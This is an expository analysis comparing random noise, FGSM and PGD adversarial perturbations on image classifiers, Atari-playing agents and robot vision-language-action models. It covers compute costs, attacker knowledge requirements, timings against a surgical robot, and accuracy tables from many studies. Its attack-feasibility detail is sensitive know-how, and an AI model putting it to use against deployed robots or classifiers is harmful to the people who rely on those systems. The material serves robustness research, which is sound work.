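A forward pass runs the network once, from input to output. A backward pass works back from the loss to the gradient. It costs about two forward passes, because at each layer it normally calculates one gradient for the weights and another for the layer's input, and each calculation is about as large as the forward one. Measured in forward passes, the cost per observation is:

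- Random noise: 0
- FGSM: 3 (one forward pass and one backward pass)
- PGD with K steps: 3K
- PGD with K steps, repeated from R random starts: 3KR

These figures are slightly too high. The attacker doesn't need the gradient with respect to the weights, and code that skips it reduces the compute for each gradient step from about 3 forward passes to about 2.

PGD with 10 steps and 5 random starts takes about as much compute as 150 forward passes per observation. (Finding the agent's clean action and comparing the five results takes six more.) An attack on an agent repeats this throughout the episode. *RedVLA* (2026), a study of robot models in simulation, uses episodes of up to 520 time steps. One of its models, OpenVLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands and makes a new decision at every step. Attacking every decision in a 520-step episode would take about as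 much compute as 78,000 ordinary decisions. Another model, π0, plans several movements at once and makes a new decision only every ten steps, which reduces the total to about 7,800.

The five starts don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can run them in parallel. The ten steps must run in order, because each begins where the previous one ended. Extra steps therefore make the attack take longer, while extra restarts mostly add computation.

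Computing gradients also takes memory. A forward pass can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, faced this problem with a robot model that runs the same block of its network 12 times per decision. They used activation checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some of the results, but adds computing because the rest must be recalculated during the backward pass. On OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with about 7 billion parameters, ten-step PGD took about ten times as much computing as FGSM, so they ran it at only one budget, compared with five for FGSM.

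### Random search with the same computing

One random perturbation takes much less compute than one PGD perturbation, so comparing one of each doesn't match the attacks on compute. An attacker who can run 150 forward passes could instead draw 150 random-sign perturbations, run the network on each and keep the most harmful.

On a linear score, this helps surprisingly little. Let M be the largest effect among N draws, measured in standard deviations of a single draw. For any t > 0,

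exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N · exp(t²/2)

The first inequality is Jensen's. The second holds because exp(tM) is no larger than the sum of the N exponentials, each of which has an average of at most exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln N) gives

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N)

For N = 150 random draws, the limit is about 3.2 standard deviations. One gradient step on a score with 28,224 equally weighted inputs achieves 168 standard deviations, the √d ratio derived earlier, and takes 3 passes instead of 150. The best of 3 random draws averages only 0.85. A million draws raise the limit to just 5.3, and by the same bound random search would need at least 10¹⁵³² draws to average half of FGSM's effect.

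With 11 inputs, the gradient step achieves only 3.3 standard deviations, and random search becomes competitive. If the weights are equal, 150 random-sign draws have a 59% chance of including one with at most one wrong sign. Such a draw has at least 82% of FGSM's effect. On average, the best of the 150 draws has about 75% of FGSM's effect. The attacker could also try all 2,048 combinations of signs, which is certain to find the worst one if the score is linear.

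Another method needs even less computation. The attacker runs the network on the clean input, then raises one input at a time by a tiny amount and records whether the loss goes up. This gives the sign of every gradient entry, and so the FGSM perturbation, without using the weights. With 11 inputs it takes 12 forward passes, four times the computation of FGSM. With 28,224 inputs it takes 28,225 passes, about 9,400 times the computation of FGSM. Knowing the weights therefore saves an attacker far more computation when the target is images than when it is a handful of sensor readings.

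Trinh and colleagues provide a rough test on a real network. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT's camera images with Square Attack, a random search that keeps a change only if it raises the loss. After 100 queries per attack, the robot still completed 95.5% of its tasks, compared with 96.5% without an attack. Ten-step PGD, which takes about as much computation as 30 forward passes, reduced this to 18.2%. Square Attack is a stronger search than independent random draws, so its failure here is good evidence that the linear calculation is broadly right for images.

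### Measured times

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul et al., 2021) gives an early set of timings. In its Pong tests, run with ε = 0.01 on an NVIDIA Quadro P5000 graphics card, the agents took 0.6 ms on average to respond to an observation, and FGSM took 1.8 ms to compute a perturbation. Across the five agents timed in the paper, two of them simulated robots, FGSM took between 2.3 and 3.6 times as long as the agent's response, which agrees well with the count of three passes.

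The paper concludes that FGSM is too slow to use in real time because it takes longer than the agent's response. This standard is strict because it assumes that the agent reads each observation the moment it appears and that the attacker can't delay it. The agents received a new state every 67 ms, so an attacker who could delay each one by 2 ms would still finish well before the next one arrived. The paper also claims that FGSM takes longer than the interval between states, but its own timings contradict this.

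Their own solution was a universal perturbation, a single δ calculated in advance and added to every observation. Adding it took 0.027 ms, but calculating it took about 36 seconds for one of the Pong agents, so it uses less total computing time than FGSM only after roughly 28,600 observations, or half an hour of play. Its main advantage is that the slow calculation is finished before the game begins. FGSM was generally stronger at the smallest budgets, but at ε = 0.01 both methods ruined the play of nearly every agent on three Atari games.

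*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) timed the gradient attacks on ordinary processors, without a graphics card. Against a DQN playing Pong, FGSM took 6 ms per observation and 20-step PGD took 94 ms. Both reduced the agent's return to −21, the worst possible score, so PGD's extra 88 ms gained the attacker nothing in that game. *ACADIA* describes its own attacks, which took up to about 140 ms, as realistic for time-sensitive applications. At the 67 ms interval that Tekgul and co-authors used, a Pong agent would receive two more states within 140 ms.

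In a thesis with the same title, Ali (2022) added timings for a simulated walking robot. FGSM took 5 ms and 20-step PGD took only 10 ms. If each step takes the same time and the rest is fixed overhead, the overhead is about 4.7 ms and each step takes about 0.26 ms. For networks this small, the number of passes poorly predicts how long an attack takes.

Each attack step is slow on models with billions of parameters. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by attacking only OpenVLA's vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. Its version of PGD pushes these features away from their clean values, so the gradient never has to pass through the much larger language model behind the encoder. Each attack step took about 0.06 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, and the attack needed about 17 GB of memory. Six attack steps take about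 0.36 seconds, which is about seven time steps in *RedVLA*'s simulator, at 20 time steps per second. A real robot would keep moving during that time, whereas a simulator can pause until the attacker has finished computing.

The same paper claims that PGD is several orders of magnitude faster than an earlier attack, which needed about 15 hours to produce a visible patch. This compares one PGD step with computing a whole patch, which the attacker can then reuse without further computation. At six steps per image, PGD would also take 15 hours to attack 150,000 images, or 300 images in each of the 500 trials in one of the paper's test suites. PGD is still far quicker to start, and its perturbations are much harder to see.

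Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, measured attacks on a physical surgical robot working on soft models of tissue. For a task that involved removing a piece of foam, they timed how long each attack took to generate and load one perturbation:

| Robot policy | Random noise | Universal perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 84 ms |
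| π0 | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 3,050 ms |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 4,642 ms |

Diffusion Policy runs its network many times to produce one command, and the gradient has to pass back through every run. This is a likelier reason for PGD's longer times than model size, the paper's explanation, because π0 is much larger than Diffusion Policy and took less time to attack. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps, so the time per step can't be calculated.

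PGD's slowness also made it easier to detect. Nine students watched recordings of the attacked robot and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took 1.8 seconds on average to notice PGD and 6.3 seconds to notice the universal perturbation. PGD's perturbations were about as hard to see as the universal one by the paper's measure of image similarity, but computing them visibly slowed the video. The authors call this experiment informal, and it covered only 27 trials.

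### Reusing perturbations and choosing when to attack

An attacker can also save work by computing fewer perturbations. Kos and Song tested three ways of doing this with FGSM on Pong, all with ε = 0.001:

- They perturbed every tenth frame and left the others clean. This did little harm.
- They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.
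- They perturbed a frame only when the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, was above a threshold. This was very effective with about 120 perturbed frames per episode, whereas perturbing every tenth frame used about 125 and did much less damage.

Reuse reduces FGSM's average computation from 3 forward passes per frame to 0.3. It probably works because consecutive frames of Pong look alike, so the gradient's signs change little from one to the next.

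Attacking only at chosen moments alters fewer frames but takes more computation than reusing perturbations, because the attacker has to run the network on every frame to read the value estimate. An episode with 125 perturbations, one every ten frames, has about 1,250 frames. If the value estimate comes from the same forward pass that FGSM needs, the total is about 1,250 + 2 × 120 = 1,490 forward passes. Computing a new FGSM perturbation for every frame would take 3,750, and reusing perturbations would take 375. Choosing the moment is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection than to one who is short of computing power.

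These results come from one agent playing one simple game. Tekgul and co-authors warn that a perturbation based on a few observations may work less well where future observations are harder to predict. They adapted FGSM to produce a universal perturbation by averaging the gradients of several inputs and taking the signs of the result. This perturbation fooled a classifier of unrelated photographs on at most 30% of images, compared with 78% for one made by a more elaborate method.

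Reusing one perturbation can also weaken an attack on a robot. In the foam task, Jin and colleagues found that ACT succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without an attack, 6 of 10 under the universal perturbation and none under PGD. But π0 failed every trial under both attacks. With only ten trials per condition, small differences between these numbers mean little.

### What the attacker must know and see

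Every attack here requires a way to alter the agent's observations. Beyond that, the requirements differ:

| Attack | Weights or a substitute? | Current observation before the agent acts? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | no | none |
| Best of N random draws | no | yes | N responses from the network to the same observation |
| Universal perturbation | yes | no | stored observations, collected in advance |
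| FGSM and PGD | yes | yes | time to compute before the agent acts |

Random noise loses its main advantage if the attacker tries several draws and picks the best, because the attacker must then see how the agent responds to each one. An agent in a game or robot normally responds only once before the situation changes, so the attacker would need to pause the game or robot, or query the agent separately. PGD also tries many perturbations, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can run every step on the copy and give the real agent only the finished perturbation.

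An attacker has more trouble seeing the observation in time when the agent uses several frames at once. The Pong agents of Tekgul and co-authors choose each action from four frames, and FGSM computes a different perturbation for each frame. By the time the fourth frame arrives, the agent may already have stored clean copies of the first three. Tekgul and co-authors therefore designed a universal perturbation that is the same for every frame, so the attacker can add it to each one as it arrives. Calculating it for the DQN agent took 138 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for the version that varies between frames. The same-for-every-frame version was effective from about ε = 0.006.

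An attacker may not need all of a model's weights. *ADVLA*'s attack uses the weights of OpenVLA's vision encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, but not those of the language model or the part that produces the commands. Jin and colleagues assume full access to the weights on the grounds that developers increasingly release robot policies openly. This assumption fails for closed systems. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) notes that white-box attacks on robot models need both the weights and the format of the model's commands, and that earlier attempts to avoid these requirements still relied on some access to the target or to a similar robot model.

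## How do the three compare on image classifiers?

On classifiers trained only on clean images, random noise usually has to be many times larger than a gradient perturbation to cause as many errors. PGD generally needs the smallest budget and can bring accuracy close to zero. FGSM falls in between, but the number of errors it causes sometimes levels off or even falls as its budget grows. Classifiers give the clearest comparison because each image has one correct label and one outcome. All the gradient attacks below are white-box.

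### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, a linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% of the perturbed images wrong. A maxout network, a type of deep network popular at the time, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another maxout network, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, but they had rescaled the pixels, so this ε isn't equivalent to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

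Kurakin and colleagues attacked a classifier of larger photographs, Inception v3, which was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used 50,000 photographs and budgets (ε) up to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about level until ε = 32 and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, where the perturbation ruins the picture for people too. Their iterative attack, which took 20 steps at ε = 16, reduced accuracy more than FGSM did up to about ε = 48.

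### Measured distances to a wrong label

An experimenter can also search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each image, instead of fixing a budget and counting errors. If the attack is perfect, the results also give the accuracy at any budget ε, which is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly and that need a perturbation larger than ε to change the label.

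Fawzi and colleagues measured these distances for semi-random noise, which limits the attacker to m random directions out of d. They tested four networks on 1,000 images each. The table gives the length the noise needs to succeed, as a multiple of the length of the shortest successful perturbation of any kind. The top row gives the predicted multiple, √(d/m).

| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
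|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 10.4 |

The measured lengths are slightly above the prediction when m is small. For MNIST, a perfectly flat boundary would also produce this excess. The images have 784 pixels, so 1% of the directions is about eight. Occasionally all eight run almost parallel to the boundary, and the perturbation then has to be very long. With a flat boundary, these draws would raise the average to about 11, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The measured values were 10.5 and 3.4.

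Unlucky draws can't explain the excess for the two VGG networks, because 1% of the inputs is about 1,500 directions. The networks' boundaries may curve slightly, or the search may not have found the shortest perturbations.

For purely random noise (m = 1), Fawzi and colleagues gave an example instead of averages. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values, so the √d rule predicts that noise must be about 390 times as long as the worst-case perturbation. VGG-F mistook their photograph of a cauliflower for an artichoke after each attack, and the random noise was plainly visible. With ten random directions, the predicted multiple falls to about 120, and the perturbation was much harder to see.

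Another perturbation consisted entirely of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. This left the attacker one direction for every 228 inputs, for which the rule predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimum length. The rule applies only loosely, because the words weren't random directions. The network labelled the perturbed image a pineapple, although the image looked unchanged.

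### All three attacks on the same kind of network

Experiments that run all three attacks at several budgets are surprisingly rare. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, comes close. It tests a standard 50-layer network, ResNet50, with FGSM and ten-step PGD on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with Gaussian noise on MNIST. Accuracy under the gradient attacks was as follows, in per cent:

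| ε | FGSM, MNIST | PGD, MNIST | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.005 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 41.5 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 55.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 72.6 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 49.8 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 38.1 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 32.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 0 |

The noise tests used much larger perturbations, which the thesis describes by their standard deviation σ:

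| σ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST, % | 93.4 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 28.6 |

No noise test used the same budget as a gradient attack, but noise did much less damage even at a larger budget. Noise with σ = 0.2 has about the same Euclidean length as an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.2, which is four times the largest gradient budget in the thesis, yet it left accuracy at 93.4%. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 32.4% under FGSM and 6.6% under PGD. Accuracy under noise must therefore be nearly flat over the whole range in which the gradient attacks go from harmless to highly damaging.

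Comparing the attacks at a fixed error rate is more useful here than comparing them at a fixed budget. Manchingal ran the same tests on a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as uncertain, and on an ensemble method, which combines several predictions. The table shows the smallest tested budget at which each network got at least half of the MNIST images wrong. The number in brackets is a straight-line estimate between the two neighbouring tests.

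| Network | Noise (σ) | FGSM (ε) | PGD (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.6 (0.55) | 0.03 (0.030) | 0.02 (0.011) |
| Bayesian | 0.6 (0.56) | 0.04 (0.039) | 0.02 (0.018) |
| Ensemble | 0.6 (0.57) | 0.03 (0.021) | 0.02 (0.015) |

By these estimates, across all three networks, noise had to be 14 to 27 times as large as FGSM's perturbation and 32 to 48 times as large as PGD's. FGSM's perturbation had to be 1.4 to 2.6 times as large as PGD's.

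The multiples for noise are of the same order as √784 = 28, but they don't test the √d rule. If there were only one flat boundary near an image, noise could cause errors in at most half of the draws, because the other half would push the image away from the boundary. Error rates above 50% are possible because a digit has nine wrong labels, with boundaries in several directions.

The estimates are rough for two other reasons, though neither could plausibly explain a factor of 14. The thesis gives the standard network's clean MNIST accuracy as both 98.90% and 99.12%, so the noise and gradient tests may have used separately trained copies. The stall in the noise curve between σ = 0.3 and 0.4 is also odd, because the Bayesian network and the ensemble each lost about 15 percentage points over the same interval.

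PGD took ten steps of 1/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.039. Raising ε from 0.04 to 0.05 therefore changed nothing, and PGD could lower MNIST accuracy below 6.6% with other settings. At ε = 0.005, both attacks were almost harmless, and PGD left MNIST accuracy slightly higher than FGSM did, by about 65 images in 10,000.

### Where PGD pulls ahead of FGSM

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) show the gap between FGSM and PGD more clearly in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for two passes through the data and attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD at the same six budgets.

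| ε | FGSM accuracy, % | PGD accuracy, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

At first the gap widens with the budget, as expected from the curvature argument. It then closes because both attacks leave almost no images correctly classified. Results from a single budget can therefore be misleading, since the extra steps seem essential at ε = 0.15 but nearly useless at ε = 0.30.

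The ratio between the numbers of images still classified correctly under each attack is less affected by this floor. At ε = 0.15, FGSM left 1.9 times as many images correctly classified as PGD did. The ratio was 4.6 at ε = 0.20 and 4.2 at ε = 0.30, where FGSM left 172 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified and PGD left 41.

PGD caused more errors than FGSM despite having a shorter reach. It started from a random point and took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move each pixel by at most 0.2 from that point. At ε = 0.30, only the third of pixels that start at least 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss can reach the edge of the budget. On a linear loss, and ignoring the limits on brightness, this PGD would have only about 56% of FGSM's effect. Recalculating the gradient at each step must therefore have more than made up for the shorter reach.

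Hummel and colleagues also repeated PGD at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, and accuracy varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%. Restarts could still help, because each run may fail on different images. An attacker who kept the best of the five results for each image would reduce accuracy to 32.36% or lower, possibly much lower.

The ε at which an attack causes 50% error on the same test set can differ greatly between networks. By straight-line estimates, it was 0.166 under FGSM and 0.130 under PGD for the small network. For Manchingal's ResNet50, the estimates were 0.030 and 0.011, even though its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Both experiments appear to scale pixels from 0 to 1. Readers therefore learn little from a figure such as an FGSM budget of 0.17 on MNIST unless they know which network it applies to, and an experimenter can't safely combine a noise curve from one network with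 a PGD curve from another.

### When a larger FGSM step does less harm

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, found a much larger gap between FGSM and PGD than either of the digit experiments. Before testing any defence, they attacked two undefended classifiers: a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The images came from Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes of ImageNet, and both networks classified more than 99% of them correctly without an attack. PGD took ten steps of ε/4 from a random start. Accuracy is again in per cent, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale:

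| Network and attack | ε = 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, FGSM | 92.3 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| ResNet50, PGD | 13.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Transformer, FGSM | 91.1 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Transformer, PGD | 17.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

As the budget grew, FGSM levelled off on the transformer and became slightly weaker on ResNet50. PGD caused errors on more than half of the images at the smallest budget, while FGSM stayed below a fifth at every budget. The budgets the two attacks require for a 50% error rate can't be compared because FGSM didn't reach that rate in this range.

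If an attack always found the most harmful perturbation allowed, accuracy would never rise with the budget ε, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 12. A rise in accuracy therefore means that the attack has become worse at finding harmful perturbations, not that the network has become more robust.

The most likely reason is that FGSM steps too far, as in the earlier example with two inputs. If the gradient changes within the first one or two brightness levels, most of a 12-level step follows a gradient that is no longer accurate. The rest of the step then does little more than random noise would, and it can carry the image past an error that a shorter step would have found. PGD's first step at ε = 12 is only three levels long.

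A small change to FGSM would remove the rise in accuracy. The attacker can calculate the gradient once, try several step lengths up to ε and keep any that changes the label. Each extra length takes only one forward pass. This can't lower accuracy as far as PGD does if the step's direction is poor, but it would show how much of FGSM's weakness comes from overshooting and how much from using only one gradient.

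The random start added little here. Räber and colleagues also ran the same ten steps from the clean image, and accuracy was usually within a percentage point of that under PGD. At ε = 2, starting from the clean image lowered accuracy about two points more than PGD did on both networks. PGD's advantage over FGSM therefore came from recomputing the gradient at each step.

FGSM doesn't always level off this early. On Manchingal's CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 4.1% at ε = 0.05. In *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), it reduced an undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, to 30.41% at ε = 0.01 and 11.38% at ε = 0.03. PGD reduced it to 23.06% at ε = 0.01, about seven points lower than FGSM. Part of the difference may be that Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart, since an image usually has to change more to go from church to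 golf ball than between two similar classes. But Räber and colleagues saw the same general trends on 1,000 photographs from the full ImageNet, where both networks started at about 80% accuracy.

An attack reaches a given error rate more easily on a network that is less accurate on clean images. If a network already gets 20% of clean images wrong, an attack needs to add only 30 percentage points to reach an error rate of 50%. The attack success rate avoids this problem if the experimenter counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

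### Floors that hide the differences

On large photographs, the useful range of budgets can be tiny. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, where 1 is a single brightness level in an 8-bit image. It leaves out larger budgets because every model collapsed under PGD. Testing at ε = 8, a common choice for small photographs, would have shown little except that every model fails.

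If two attacks both reduce accuracy to 0%, the results can't show which is stronger. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), an ordinary network had an accuracy of 59% under Gaussian noise, 16% under a single gradient step, and 0% under both PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On one version of the network with built-in random noise, accuracy was 13% under PGD and 8% under AutoPGD. The study measures the strength of noise on a different scale from the gradient attacks, so the 59% shows only that noise was the weakest attack as tested.

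Square Attack, the random search that barely affected the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, cut the same ordinary network's accuracy to 6%, lower than the single gradient step did. Random changes can therefore do great harm to some networks if the attacker can choose among them.

As noise overwhelms an image, a classifier with ten equally common classes ends up guessing, so its accuracy settles near 10%. A gradient attack pushes the network away from the correct label and can bring accuracy well below chance, as PGD did in most of these experiments. A 50% error rate is therefore a better threshold than 95% for comparing the three on ten classes, since all three could reach 50% but noise might never reach 95% at any budget.

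The noise test can also reveal a faulty experiment. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) tested noise, FGSM and PGD on three networks at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, and reported the highest and lowest accuracy for each attack. ResNet50 classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but at most 51.2% at any noise level. Noise of 0.001 is far too weak to lower a trained network's accuracy by 41 points, so something else, such as a difference in image preparation, probably caused most of the drop. DenseNet's figures for noise and FGSM are identical to two decimal places on two of the four image sets, which suggests a copying error. The results therefore can't be used to rank the three attacks.

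## How do they compare on agents that choose among a few actions?

FGSM severely harms game-playing agents at budgets where random noise does little, as it does with classifiers. PGD's advantage over FGSM is harder to establish, because both attacks often reduce the agent to the worst possible score and published comparisons don't always use equal budgets. Unlike with classifiers, an attack that changes every action the agent takes can also do less harm than one that changes fewer.

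### From perturbation to action to return

A perturbation harms an agent only if it changes the action, and only if the new action is worse. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) combines these conditions in one definition. Let Q be the agent's own estimate of each action's future reward, and Q* the true value under the best possible play. A state s is vulnerable at budget ε if some observation s′ within ε of s satisfies

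Q*(s, argmaxₐ Q(s′, a)) < maxₐ Q*(s, a)

The agent chooses its action based on the falsified observation s′, but the true state s determines the value of that action. When ε = 0, the definition covers the states where the agent makes a mistake without any attack.

The paper proves that an agent can play almost perfectly and still be vulnerable in nearly every state. For example, suppose a task has a single input between 0 and 1, and one of two actions is always best. The agent picks that action except in 50 narrow bands, spaced 0.02 apart and each 0.00001 wide, so it errs in only 0.05% of states. But every state lies within 0.01 of a band, so an attacker with ε = 0.01 who knows where the bands are can always cause a mistake. Uniform noise with the same ε would hit a band about once in 2,000 draws.

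Even a changed action that looks bad may not lower the agent's score. Suppose that in Pong the ball will arrive in 10 frames and the paddle needs 4 moves to reach the right spot, which leaves 6 frames to spare. Each move in the wrong direction uses up one frame and adds one move to the distance, so it reduces the spare frames by 2. After three wrong moves the agent can still return the ball if every remaining move is correct, but a fourth wrong move loses the point. This is probably why FGSM did little harm when Kos and Song applied it only to every tenth frame.

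The loss over a whole episode has a simple formula. Write V(s) for the return that the agent would expect from state s without an attack, and Q^π(s, a) for its expected return if it took action a once and then played normally. The cost of the action is

c(s, a) = V(s) − Q^π(s, a)

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) equals the expected reward at step t plus the expected value of V(sₜ₊₁). When the costs are added up over an attacked episode, all the V terms cancel except the first, which leaves

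clean return − attacked return = E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …]

This is a form of the performance difference lemma, which *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses to analyse the attack it proposes. The sum is over the states that the attacked agent reaches. In the Pong example, the first three wrong moves lose no points, but they lead to a state in which the fourth loses a point.

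The formula also suggests why random noise should reduce return even less than the share of actions it changes would imply. Noise shifts the actions' scores only slightly, so it changes the agent's choice mostly when the top two actions are nearly tied. If a DQN's Q-values are accurate, nearly tied actions are worth almost the same, and swapping them barely reduces return. FGSM can change the choice even when the gap between scores is larger, so it can cause worse mistakes.

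*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recorded the return and the share of changed actions for an agent playing Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The agent had a defence that cleans up its observations, so gradient attacks changed few of its actions. With a budget of 15/255, PGD changed 3.2% of actions, while MinBest, an attack that lowers the score of the best action, changed 7.3%. The agent's return was about the same under both attacks, at 29.0 and 29.4.

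Two stronger attacks in the same study changed almost the same share of actions but left different returns. Slightly shifting the whole picture changed 22.1% of actions and left a return of 26.8. The paper's own attack, which uses an image generator to steer the agent towards low-value actions, changed 22.8% and left a return of 21.8.

### FGSM on Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C, the last two of which learn a probability for each action. All the agents had the same network design. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best and averaged the return over ten episodes.

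White-box FGSM substantially reduced the return for every game and every algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the return by at least half. FGSM needed budgets of about 0.03 and 0.17 to reach a 50% error rate on the two digit classifiers described earlier. Part of this difference may come from the number of inputs, which was 28,224 for the game-playing agents and 784 for the digit classifiers. The two measures also aren't equivalent, since an agent can lose half its return without getting half its decisions wrong, for example by making a few mistakes as the ball approaches in Pong.

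Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with the matching ℓ2 budget of ε√d, where d is the number of inputs, and with an ℓ1 budget of εd on the sum of the absolute changes. With ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. With this budget, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one in one frame of Pong, and the agent missed the real ball.

At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack generally did the most damage. This ranking says little about agents, because the ℓ1 budget permits every perturbation that the other two permit and many more. On a linear score with weights w, and ignoring the limits on brightness, the best perturbations under the three budgets have effects of

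ε‖w‖₁ ≤ ε√d ‖w‖₂ ≤ εd · maxᵢ |wᵢ|

The three are equally effective only when all the weights have the same magnitude. In a game where a small ball matters more than the background, the weights are probably very uneven, so concentrating the change on a few pixels is much more effective, but also much easier to see.

DQN agents were the most fragile, especially under the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is possibly because a DQN's Q-values often lie close together, since the agent can correct a single bad move on the next frame. TRPO and A3C raise the probability of whichever action does better, which can push the actions' scores further apart even when their values differ only slightly. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also had at most three agents for each game and algorithm, so their ranking may not hold for other games.

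More recent results on Breakout don't show the same pattern. He and colleagues attacked agents trained with the same three algorithms and with PPO, a successor to TRPO. They limited the perturbations by their ℓ2 norm and averaged ten runs:

| Algorithm | Return without attack | Return under FGSM | Share kept under FGSM | Return under AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 9.6% | 6.6 |
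| A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 8.3% | 6.0 |
| PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 9.5% | 6.9 |

The DQN agent kept a slightly larger share of its return than the other three. But FGSM ruined the performance of all four, which could have hidden a difference that would appear at smaller perturbation budgets.

The last column shows the results for He and colleagues' own attack, AAT, a network trained to choose perturbations based on their effect on later rewards. FGSM targets only the current decision. The agents scored 34 to 41 points under FGSM and 6 to 8 under AAT, so even a very successful FGSM attack can be far from the most harmful one.

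### Random noise on Atari games

Kos and Song compared noise with FGSM on an A3C agent that played Pong from 42 × 42-pixel frames. Noise drawn from the interval between 0 and β did little harm up to β = 0.02 but severely reduced the return at β = 0.05 and above. FGSM was already effective at ε = 0.001, the smaller of the two budgets they tested. The ratio of β to ε suggests that noise had to be between 20 and 50 times as large as the FGSM perturbation to be effective. This range includes 42, the square root of the number of values in a frame (1,764).

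This agreement with the √d rule is partly luck. The noise was one-sided, and its root-mean-square change per pixel was β/√3, or 0.012 for β = 0.02 and 0.029 for β = 0.05. The noise therefore had to be 12 to 29 times as large as the FGSM perturbation in Euclidean length.

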